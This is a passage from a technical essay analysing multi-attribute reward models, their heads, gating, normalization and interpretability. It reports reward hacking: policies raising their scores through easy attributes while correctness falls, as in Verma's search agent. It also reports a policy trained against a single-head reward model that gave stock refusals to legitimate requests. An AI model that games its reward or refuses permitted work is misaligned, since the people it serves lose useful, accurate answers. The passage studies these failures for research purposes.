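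CorrGap needs only scores and human ratings, so a developer could also use it on the heads of a reward model. HelpSteer2 would be difficult to use for this because it has few answers on which helpfulness and correctness clearly differ. CorrGap treats the human ratings as the truth, so if those ratings contain a halo effect, a head that copied it could still get a small gap.

Correlated scores alone don't prove that a head is faulty, because the qualities themselves may be correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay scoring. The judges' raw halo values were 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers tend to be good at several things. After a statistical calibration removed this effect, the judges' median halo on one set of essays was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, the median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The judges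 mostly separated the traits better than the human raters did, so heads trained to reproduce human ratings may also learn the raters' halo.

Some developers respond to correlated scores by dropping most of them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a set of open language models, used a judge to rate answers for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Helpfulness correlated at 0.64 to 0.75 with the other three, even after controlling for the prompt and the model that wrote the answer. A later stage of training used helpfulness alone. Truthfulness did slightly better on average across three benchmarks, but the paper rejected it as the least representative score because it correlated least with the others. That is a sensible reason not to let truthfulness stand for all four scores, but it also means truthfulness would add the most as a separate check.

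### How heads on one backbone move together

If two linear heads with weights w_a and w_b share a representation h, as they do in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, their scores and the covariance between them are

$$r_a = w_a \cdot h, \qquad r_b = w_b \cdot h, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(r_a, r_b) = w_a^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_b$$

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the features in h. Two heads can therefore have completely different weights and still produce correlated scores.

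Suppose h has only two features, each with a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. The correctness head has weights (1, 0) and the coherence head has weights (0, 1), so each score equals one of the features. The two scores therefore correlate at 0.8, even though the cosine between the weight vectors is 0 (perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0, and vectors in the same direction have a cosine of 1).

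This correlation could have two causes. Writers who get their facts right may also write clearly, or the backbone may respond to a factual error by changing both features. An editor can find out which by inserting a false sentence that reads just as clearly as the rest:

| | Change in the two features | Change in correctness score | Change in coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone 1: the qualities go together in ordinary text | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
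| Backbone 2: an error changes both features | (−1, −0.6) | −1 | −0.6 |

The coherence head passes the isolation test on backbone 1 and fails it on backbone 2, even though the heads, the cosine and the correlation on ordinary answers are the same in both cases.

A different coherence head could fix the problem with backbone 2. With weights of (−0.6, 1), the false sentence would change the coherence score by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Regression can find these weights if raters judged coherence separately from accuracy. If raters took off points for coherence whenever they noticed an error, the head that failed the isolation test, with weights of (0, 1), might match their ratings better.

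Similar weights don't guarantee similar scores either. Heads with weights (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. But if the two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, the scores correlate at −0.83. Both heads give the first feature the most weight, but it varies so little that most of the variation in the scores comes from the second feature, which the heads weight in opposite directions.

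Training two heads to have perpendicular weights doesn't guarantee that their scores are uncorrelated, because the features they share may be correlated. *ODIN* (2024) trained one head for length and another for quality on shared features, and used an orthogonality loss to separate them. It also used a loss based on length itself, perhaps because perpendicular weights alone might not have kept length out of the quality score.

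### What happens inside ArmoRM?

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of similar size. It uses about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench for each model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running representation, so a linear head's score splits into a sum of contributions from individual components. Both models have 32 layers with two components each, an attention part and a feed-forward part. For each group of pairs, Nadaf listed the ten components with the largest contributions. He then measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of components on both by the number on at least one.

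The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 in the Skywork model and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Any two groups therefore shared nine or ten of their ten listed components in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's components are more specific to each kind of pair, but most of the important ones are still shared.

A "safety" result in this comparison describes how the model handles RewardBench's safety pairs, not how its safety head works. For ArmoRM, *reward-lens* by default averages the weights of all 19 heads, so the result leaves out the gate and can't be attributed to any one head. The models also had different training data, so the difference in overlap may not come from their multi-attribute and single-score designs.

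Nadaf also compared the directions in the representation that correspond to the four qualities. The cosines between them ranged from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM and from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork. Nadaf describes ArmoRM's directions as aligned, though the lowest value is below the library's threshold of 0.5 for that label. The directions are clearly not perpendicular, but as the two-feature example shows, a cosine alone doesn't determine whether the scores move together.

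The study's main result is that a component's contribution to the score is a poor predictor of its causal effect. To measure causal effects, Nadaf ran each model on the better answer of a pair, replaced one component's output with the output that component gave on the worse answer, and recorded the change in score. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork.

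In one Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward component made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first layer's feed-forward component changed the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf explains that other components can make up for a missing late one, but every later layer depends on the early ones. Still, the 30.31-point change is suspiciously large, because the better and worse answers in the helpfulness group differed by only 6.4 points on average. The replacement may have put the network into a state that no real text would produce, a risk of this method that Nadaf acknowledges.

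These findings need repeating on more data. Nadaf is the sole author and ran the causal test on one pair per attribute in each model. The library's probes for biases such as confident wording or flattery used one to three pairs each. ArmoRM appeared to reward confident wording and Skywork to penalize it, but that comparison used only two pairs, and Nadaf recommends at least 30.

The distinction between contribution and cause also applies to attribute scores. When answer A lost to answer B at equal weights, safety contributed −0.25 to the margin. That figure is the exact effect of the safety scores on the margin, but it doesn't show that the scores differed because one answer was safer than the other.

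### Changing one quality at a time

A direct causal test changes the text instead of the network. A language model can be asked to rewrite an answer so that only one quality changes, but it often changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. It changes the quality, then changes it back, and compares the two rewrites. Any polish the rewriter adds incidentally should then be present in both.

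In one example, the rewriter has to make a film review full of typos start with a consonant instead of a vowel, but it also corrects the spelling.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect on the score, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by two points.

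Simple comparisons of answers with and without an attribute can be just as misleading. Reber and colleagues found that, on several leading reward models, such comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than *RATE* did. They suggest that much of the reported bias towards long answers may come from how researchers measured it. The same objection applies to ArmoRM's verbosity correction, which relies on correlations.

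Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes don't depend on which way it changes the quality, and that they add to the reward independently of that quality. Correcting typos meets the first assumption if the rewriter does it every time. That assumption is harder to meet for helpfulness, because a rewriter will probably lengthen an answer to make it more helpful and shorten it to make it less helpful, so the change in length wouldn't cancel.

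*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses another two-way check. After proposing a behavior that might explain why one answer scored higher, it adds that behavior to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and scores both again. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, the explanation is more convincing than if only one of them changes as expected.

These methods test the total reward, and controlled tests of individual heads seem to be rare. They would be simple to run, since a multi-attribute model produces every score at once. A developer could rewrite answers to change each of the five HelpSteer attributes in turn and record the effect on all five heads. In a five-by-five table of the results, the diagonal would show whether each head responds to its own attribute, and the other 20 entries would show whether it also responds to the others. Reber and colleagues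 paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Deciding what the table should look like is harder, because not every non-zero entry off the diagonal is a fault. If a user asks for a date and an editor changes it to the wrong one, the answer becomes less helpful as well as less correct, so both scores should fall. The developer could have different people rate different attributes of the edited answers, to limit the halo effect, and compare the change in each head's score with the change in the human ratings.

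### Sparse features instead of labelled heads

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) criticize labelled heads because people have to rate every attribute separately, and the resulting correctness score still doesn't show what in the answer raised or lowered it. Their alternative, SARM, identifies features that a language model has already learned.

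It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an internal representation as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Training has two stages:

1. The autoencoder learns from about 50 million text sequences, using a Llama 3 model's representation of the last token in each sentence, halfway through the network. For the 8B model, the published settings give 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active at once.
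2. Zhang and colleagues discard the layers above the midpoint, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and add a linear head that gives each feature a weight. They then train the head and the remaining layers on pairwise preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight. No one rates separate attributes. After training, GPT-4o labels the features from passages that activate them.

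| Model | Parameters | RewardBench 2, overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3B | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| SARM-4B, autoencoder trained on individual tokens | 4.3B | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| SARM-4B, random encoder | 4.3B | 68.4 | 88.9 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7B | 64.2 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, single score | 7.5B | 71.8 | 94.2 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, quantile heads | 7.5B | 70.7 | 94.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5B | 66.5 | 82.2 |

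SARM-4B had the highest overall score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on the same benchmark, at 84.1. The result still shows that a reward model can use sparse features without losing much accuracy. The score dropped by 5.2 points with a random encoder, which suggests that the learned features helped. Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary linear head at the same midpoint, trained on the same preferences, which would show whether sparse features reduce accuracy.

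Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust one value. They multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else, including the unsafe answers to the same prompts. Changing a weight can't affect answers where the feature is inactive, so this selectivity mainly shows where the feature is active. It doesn't show that making an answer safer would activate the feature, because a feature that detected the stock phrases of a polite refusal could produce the same result.

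Feature names have the same problem as head names. GPT-4o named one feature "Ethical considerations", but one of the three passages listed for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, named "Derogatory and offensive", is active on advice to keep a low profile and use aliases. The names may capture a real tendency, but an outsider who raised the weight on ethical considerations might also be rewarding polite sign-offs. The rating guidelines for a HelpSteer head at least specify in advance what its score should mean, whereas GPT-4o named the features after training, so the names weren't a standard the features had to meet.

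*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well unlabelled features match named attributes. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, then matched each attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, to the feature that correlated with it most strongly. On new data, the average correlation was only 0.26. Using controlled rewrites and measured differences in each attribute during training raised it to 0.55. SARM's autoencoder learned from far more text, so its features may match better, but the comparison suggests that labels still help.

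Training without the measured differences lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.17, and training without the rewrites lowered the share of edits that moved a feature in the expected direction from 99% to 75%. Ratings and controlled pairs therefore seem to complement each other in training as well as in testing.

Liu and colleagues used the features to correct five single-score reward models without retraining their backbones. If C is the covariance between the representation h and an attribute's feature, the corrected head is

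$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

Setting λ = 1 makes w′ · C = 0, so the reward no longer correlates with that attribute on the data used to calculate C. On three tests of bias, combining several such corrections raised accuracy by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. A developer could apply the same formula to one head, for example to remove the influence of length from a helpfulness score. As with ArmoRM's correction, a head with zero correlation on one dataset could still fail the isolation test, so the developer would still need to check it with controlled pairs.

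## What happens when a model is trained against the combined score?

During training, the policy writes new answers, and the learning algorithm makes those with the highest combined scores more common. An error that affects one answer in a thousand can therefore dominate training if the policy learns to produce those answers. The same error would barely change the reward model's score on a ranking test such as RewardBench, which uses existing answers.

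Selection alone creates part of the problem. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently around zero in bell curves with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}=s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, an answer that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.5, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The gap between score and expected quality therefore grows from 0.5 to 2 as the policy reaches higher scores. The gap can be larger in real training, because the policy can also move towards kinds of answers on which the errors are unusually large.

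### Easy gains can pay for hard losses

With a combined score, the policy can raise the total through whichever attribute is easiest to improve. Suppose that improving attribute i by a_i has a cost of c_i a_i² because the policy must drift from its starting point. Maximizing the weighted gains minus these costs gives

$$a_i = \frac{w_i}{2c_i}$$

If correctness is ten times as hard to improve as formatting and the weights are equal, formatting improves ten times as much. If the weight on correctness is tripled, formatting still improves more than three times as much. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, with the policy often concentrating on a reward that is much easier to earn than the others, whatever the weights.

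No attribute gets worse in this simple model. In real answers, a change that raises one attribute can lower another, and the weighted sum still rises if the weighted gain is larger than the weighted loss. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes what seems to be a case of this. Verma trained a 4B-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward started with F1, which measures how closely the answer matches the reference answer. It added points for grounding (whether the answer's words appear in the retrieved text) and subtracted points for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed search commands.

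At step 500 of training, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent made about one search per question and had a grounding score of about 88%, so it scored well on the reward terms that didn't require a correct answer. Training collapsed around step 1,302, with answers that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

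His solution was to multiply the behavior terms by a number that depends on correctness. If B is the total for behavior, the new reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma calls the multiplier a gate, but it has no learned parameters, unlike ArmoRM's gate. Liu and colleagues recommend a stricter gate that counts the easy reward only if the hard one reaches a threshold. They report that this improved the prioritized objective more than a larger weight did, and that changing the weights then had effects closer to what they intended.

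Multiplying the behavior score by correctness removes penalties as well as bonuses when an answer is wrong, so the agent is no longer penalized for useless searches in those cases. If the penalties total more than about 1.37, a perfect answer scores below a wrong one. Verma also warns that the method gives almost no guidance on tasks where F1 is nearly always zero.

His results support the multiplier, but they don't show that the plain sum caused the collapse. When he later removed the multiplier from his best setup, training didn't collapse, though the results were worse. The fall in accuracy is also hard to measure precisely. Two evaluations of his best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, an unexplained gap larger than the drop between steps 500 and 1,000.

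### A head that absorbs length

*ODIN* (2024) tried to prevent the policy from earning a higher score just by writing longer answers. Its reward model has separate heads for length and quality, and their sum has to predict which answer people prefer. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone. If a long answer leads by 2 points and its length accounts for 1.5 of them, only the remaining 0.5 should count. ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same aim.

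*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* later tested *ODIN* with a 2B backbone, on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. The gold score rose modestly when *ODIN* picked the best of several answers, but fell when a policy was trained against it with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that correcting for length alone isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. That is fair for overall quality, but the gold score doesn't measure length, so *ODIN* may still have kept answers short.

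### Training preference and attribute heads together

The same paper proposes SMORM, a model with a preference head and several attribute heads trained together on one backbone. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs plus the squared error on attribute ratings, and the two datasets don't need to share any prompts or answers. After training, a developer can use the preference head alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of both.

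In the policy experiments, the attribute ratings came from HelpSteer2 and the prompts from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences also used to train the gold model. SMORM's preference pairs came from Unified-Feedback in the familiar condition and from another dataset, Skywork80K, in the unfamiliar one. The paper tested each reward model with PPO and with best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes up to 405 answers and the reward model picks one.

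On familiar prompts, PPO against an ordinary preference model raised the gold score slowly at first and then lowered it, while the preference model's own score kept rising. With SMORM, the gold score rose throughout. SMORM also did best on unfamiliar prompts. Averaging the scores of a separate preference model and attribute model also brought steady gains on unfamiliar prompts, but in best-of-n selection the average did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak.

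SMORM's advantage partly depends on the size of the reward model. With a 7B backbone, the ordinary preference model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although SMORM still scored higher. All of these results rely on one gold model, so they measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

Joint training improved accuracy on RewardBench as well:

| Score used | Backbone | Preference pairs and ratings | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
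|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference head | Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Preference head | Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Mean of attributes | Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mean of attributes | Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Mean of attributes | Mistral 7B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Mean of attributes | Mistral 7B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |

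The attribute scores improved most, but they started from a weak baseline. A plain mean of the HelpSteer2 scores gives verbosity the same weight as correctness, and better weights would probably have improved the results for heads trained alone. The jointly trained models were also trained on more data. The paper's claim that its 7B model beats a 70B one is based on scores of 89.0 and 88.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

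Training a policy on SMORM's preference score alone worked about as well as training it on the average of all SMORM's scores. The attribute ratings therefore seem to have helped by improving the shared backbone. A developer could get this benefit while training the policy on a single score, which would leave no combination weights for an outsider to inspect.

The paper offers a theorem to explain why the preference head is enough. Under its assumptions, the mean attribute score $\bar r$ and the preference score r_s satisfy

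$$\bar r(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

so a high preference score guarantees a minimum mean. This is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded, and any two linear heads on bounded features satisfy an inequality of this form if ε is large enough. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small. It also covers the mean and not the separate attributes, so scores of 4, 1, 4, 3 and 3 meet a minimum of 3 even if the 1 is for correctness. The paper argues that several attributes force a policy to improve on all of them, but a mean allows high scores to make up for low ones.

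According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head, because preferences and ratings both carry information about the same backbone parameters and using both gives a more precise estimate of them. This assumes that one set of parameters suits both tasks. If the raters and the people who chose between answers had different standards, training one head could make the other worse.

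### Three designs in one multimodal study

*Pragma-VL* compares three ways to produce the combined score, using a 7B model that reads images and text. GPT-4o rated the training answers from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chose one of five weightings for each prompt, ranging from helpfulness only to harmlessness only.

- The single-head model predicts only the combined score.
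- The sequential model first learns the two attributes. Its backbone and attribute heads then stay frozen while a small network learns to turn the two scores into a total.
- The parallel model trains all three outputs together, and the head for the combined score reads the backbone directly.

The table shows how accurately each reward model ranked answers whose combined scores differed by at least 2 points, and how policies trained against it performed. The win rates come from BeaverTails-V, a multimodal safety test judged by GPT-4o, where the starting model's rate is 50%. The attack rate is how often attempts to draw out unsafe answers succeeded. The last two columns are from SIUO, a test in which a harmless text and a harmless image can be dangerous together.

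| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins | Attack success | SIUO, useful | SIUO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 92.2 | 38.8 |
| Single head | 79.1 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 37.3 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| Sequential | 85.5 | 51.4 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 95.8 | 39.2 |
| Parallel | 96.3 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 31.7 | 95.2 | 63.5 |

The single-head reward model ranked 79.1% of pairs correctly, but the policy trained against it gave stock refusals even to legitimate requests, which made it nearly useless. The policy scored low on harmlessness even though fewer attacks succeeded against it than against the starting model. The judge may have given little credit to refusals without an explanation, as the study's rating guidelines do.

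The paper attributes the sequential model's weaker results to errors that pass from the attribute heads to the total. A simpler explanation is that the final network receives only the two attribute scores, not the prompt. An answer that scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness should get a total of 2 on a prompt where only helpfulness counts, and −2 where only harmlessness counts, but the final network gives it the same total in both cases. A gate that uses the prompt, like ArmoRM's, could fix this, but the paper didn't test one.

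The sequential model's total depends only on its visible helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which makes the trade-off between them easier to check. The parallel model also outputs both scores, but its total comes from a separate head, so someone who sees the scores might still be unable to work out how they relate to the reward.

Other parts of the study make its result hard to generalize. The parallel model's figures are identical to those for the full *Pragma-VL* system, whose policy had extra safety training before reinforcement learning. It isn't clear whether the other two policies had it too. The extra training doesn't explain the whole gap, since a version without it still won 58.5% on helpfulness and 65.1% on harmlessness. The researchers also replaced 10% to 15% of the rejected answers in the preference data with formulaic outputs from a single-head model. The parallel model may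 resist template refusals partly because its training data marked them as bad, although all three designs reportedly used the same data.

*Pragma-VL* extends the joint-training theorem to predict that the parallel design must have the lowest error. The proof requires the attribute ratings to add information about every parameter in the network. About 14,000 rated answers can't do this for a network with millions of trainable parameters, so the proof doesn't establish the paper's strict ranking.

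The study is good evidence that a reward model with fair ranking accuracy can ruin a policy, but much weaker evidence against single-score reward models in general. It compared the designs on one backbone, and GPT-4o both provided the labels and judged the results. Many developers have also trained useful policies against single-score models.

### Does it matter when the scores are normalized?

The learning algorithm can also change the trade-off after the reward model has scored an answer. Many recent systems, including *Pragma-VL*, use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

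When training on several rewards, developers usually add them and then normalize the total to get each answer's advantage. Liu and colleagues show that this discards information. Suppose two answers can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, even though the second answer now meets both requirements.

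Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\text{mean}_i}{\text{std}_i}$$

Here j indexes the answers and i the rewards. A final step rescales the results across the whole training batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

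One of Liu and colleagues' examples is mistaken. Three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. The paper says GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights it would not. GDPO's separate advantages are about 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they sum to zero for each answer.

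Over five runs on a tool-use task with a 1.5B model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both correctness and format. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3% with one model and 2.3% with another, and kept more answers short. A simpler change, omitting the division by the standard deviation, matched the correctness gains on the tool-use task, but the model did not learn the format.

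As with standardized scores, each weight is in effect divided by a standard deviation, but here the standard deviation is calculated only from the answers to one prompt. This is risky for the continuous scores that attribute heads produce. Suppose answer A scores 0.90 on helpfulness and 0.97 on safety, and answer B scores 0.40 and 0.98. If the scores are added first, A leads by 1.87 to 1.38. If they are normalized first, A gets 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety, B gets the reverse, and the two answers tie. A difference of 0.01 in safety, which could easily be an error in the head, cancels a difference of 0.50 in helpfulness. To check the trade-off, an outsider would need to know the order of these operations as well as the published weights.

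Later experience with separate normalization is mixed. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used GDPO to train a search agent. Verma tried a similar method on his agent's five reward terms, and none of four versions beat his single combined reward. His more convincing explanation is that separate normalization diluted the signal from correctness, because with equal weights correctness becomes one of five equally strong signals. He also argues that the terms were correlated, so their separate signals partly cancelled. But terms that rise together reinforce each other, and terms that conflict, such as grounding and the penalty for searching, also conflict in a plain sum. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures aren't all evidence against separate normalization.

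Length bias can enter at this stage too. GRPO, in the form Liu and colleagues describe, averages the loss for each answer over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training discourages long wrong answers less at each token even if the reward model has no preference for length, so even a perfect version of *ODIN* couldn't correct this bias.

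### Would more heads protect what the score leaves out?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) claims that optimization sacrifices the qualities an evaluation doesn't measure. For example, when Verma rewarded his agent only for correctness, it made far more searches than it needed, and training collapsed. But he had removed all four behavior terms at once, so the result doesn't show that the missing search penalty caused the collapse.

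If unmeasured qualities suffer, the obvious response is to add heads for them. Suppose an answer has room for 12 sentences, divided among explanation, evidence and warnings, and the value of each part is the square root of its number of sentences. If the reward model scores only explanation, the policy writes 12 sentences of explanation, for a total value of 3.46. Adding a head for evidence leads to six sentences each of explanation and evidence and raises the value to 4.90, but the policy still writes no warnings. Adding a third head, for warnings, leads to four sentences of each part and a value of 6.

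This conclusion depends on the qualities competing for space, but some qualities support each other. Helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide in HelpSteer2, so a helpfulness head gives correctness some protection even if correctness has no head of its own. That protection may weaken during training, because the policy can find answers that seem helpful but are wrong, and such answers were rare in HelpSteer2.

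A head may not protect the attribute it is named after, although the example also assumes that it does. Verma's first reward measured correctness directly, but accuracy still fell while scores on easier terms rose. A new head has its own errors that the policy can exploit, and it reduces the existing heads' share of the total. Adding a head for warnings might lead to useful warnings or to a stock paragraph of them in every answer.

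Developers can't add a head for every quality, because they have to think of each one first and then pay people or use a model to rate it. Outsiders can't look up the weight of a quality that has no head, so they can't object to it as they could to a low published weight. The penalty for drifting from the starting model gives some protection because it limits changes to every quality, including those nobody has named. A stronger penalty preserves more of what the starting model already did well but reduces the gains on the attributes the heads measure.

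## Does a learned gate expose the value judgment or only move it?

Anyone with access to ArmoRM can print the weight that its gate gives to safety on a particular prompt. But a printed weight of 0.05 doesn't explain why the figure is 0.05, or name anyone who would defend it. Whether the gate exposes the value judgment therefore depends on what an outsider is trying to check, which comes down to five questions:

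1. Can an outsider see the attribute scores?
2. Can they see the weights that combine the scores?
3. Can they find out why the weights are what they are?
4. Can they compare the weights with a stated policy?
5. Can they change the weights and predict the result?

The table answers these questions for five designs, assuming that the outsider has the model, its code and anything its developers published.

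| Design | See scores | See weights | Learn why | Compare with a policy | Change predictably |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | No | There are none | No, the reasons are spread over the training data | Only by testing its rankings | No, it needs new training |
| Fixed weights | Yes | Yes, one list | Only if a person chose and explained them | Yes, given the range of each score | Yes |
| Written switch (Llama 2) | Yes | Yes, a rule and a threshold | Partly, from Meta's paper | Yes | Yes |
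| Rubric with an explicit sum | Yes, as criteria met or missed | Yes, for each prompt | Partly, since people set the weights but a model wrote the criteria | Yes, one rubric at a time | Yes |
| Learned gate | Yes | Yes, for each prompt | Only by studying the training pairs | Only by sampling prompts | Yes for a manual override, no for retraining |

Every "yes" in the last column applies only to how existing answers are ranked. A policy trained on the new weights may respond in ways you wouldn't predict from the weights.

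Fixed weights do worse on the third question than one might expect. NVIDIA published its weights, but they came from a search on RewardBench, so the only reason for a weight of 0.8 on correctness is that it matched the benchmark's labels. Meta's switch does better because Meta also published how many unsafe answers its threshold misses, and a critic can use that figure to argue for a higher threshold. The gate is weak on the third and fourth questions. It produces a separate list of priorities for each possible prompt, so there is no single list to compare with a policy.

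### The case for the gate

The gate's main advantage is that its arithmetic is exact. For two answers to the same prompt,

$$R_A - R_B = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_{i,A} - r_{i,B}\big)$$

with nothing left over, provided that the weights are the effective ones, which include the verbosity penalty. A judge model's written explanation may not describe what actually determined its score, but these contributions always add up to the margin.

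The weights also define a trade-off between attributes. If the gate assigns g_s to safety and g_h to helpfulness, then g_s/g_h is the gain in helpfulness that makes up for losing one point of safety. In the earlier example about bathroom mould, the weights were 0.05 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, so a whole point of safety was worth only 0.053 points of helpfulness, a trade-off few developers would accept if they saw it written down. The answer that recommended mixing bleach and vinegar was 0.9 points less safe, but a lead of 0.047 on helpfulness would have offset that.

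The same calculation can be applied to ArmoRM's example prompt about synonyms, where the effective weights were −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction-following. An answer that becomes 0.1 points wordier therefore has to gain about 0.14 points on instruction-following to keep the same total. The printed weights for this prompt also include the odd weight on code complexity, which a developer can set to zero. A single-score model might have the same flaw, but a developer could not see it in the output.

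Wang and colleagues also hope that a decomposed score will let people check whether a reward model reaches its decisions in a similar way to humans. Fixed weights are easy to read but may not describe anyone's values. Weights that depend on the prompt are a more plausible match for human judgment, since most people would weigh safety differently for a question about explosives than for one about fractions. The gate outperforms fixed weights on RewardBench, which is consistent with prompt-dependent weights being closer to how people judge.

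### The case that the judgment only moves

The gate learns its weights from pooled preferences, so the mix of datasets can set the price of safety. Take answers A and B again, where A leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and B leads by 0.5 on safety. If w is the weight on helpfulness and the rest goes to safety, A's margin is 0.3w − 0.5(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.5. Suppose that many training pairs look like this one, that raters judging helpfulness choose A, and that raters judging harmlessness choose B. If a share q of the labels favours A, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals q:

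$$\sigma\big(\beta(0.8w - 0.5)\big) = q \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 0.625 + \frac{1}{0.8\,\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With a scaling factor β of 10, helpfulness gets a weight of 0.68 if 60% of the labels come from the helpfulness raters, and 0.57 if 40% do. In the first case, a point of safety is worth 0.48 points of helpfulness and A wins. In the second, it is worth 0.74 points and B wins. The winner can change just because someone downloaded more of one dataset, even if nobody changed their mind about safety.

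The ArmoRM preprint by Wang and colleagues lists the sizes of the gate's training datasets but doesn't explain their proportions or analyze the weights the gate learned. The proportions may simply reflect which public datasets were available. That would be a reasonable way to build a research model, but it wouldn't justify any particular weight on safety.

A learned weight also mixes importance with reliability. *ENCORE* points out that training gives less weight to any rule whose ratings contain a lot of noise. In ordinary linear regression, if a score equals the true quality plus random error, and the true quality is unrelated to the other scores, the fitted weight is

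$$w_{\text{fitted}} = w_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

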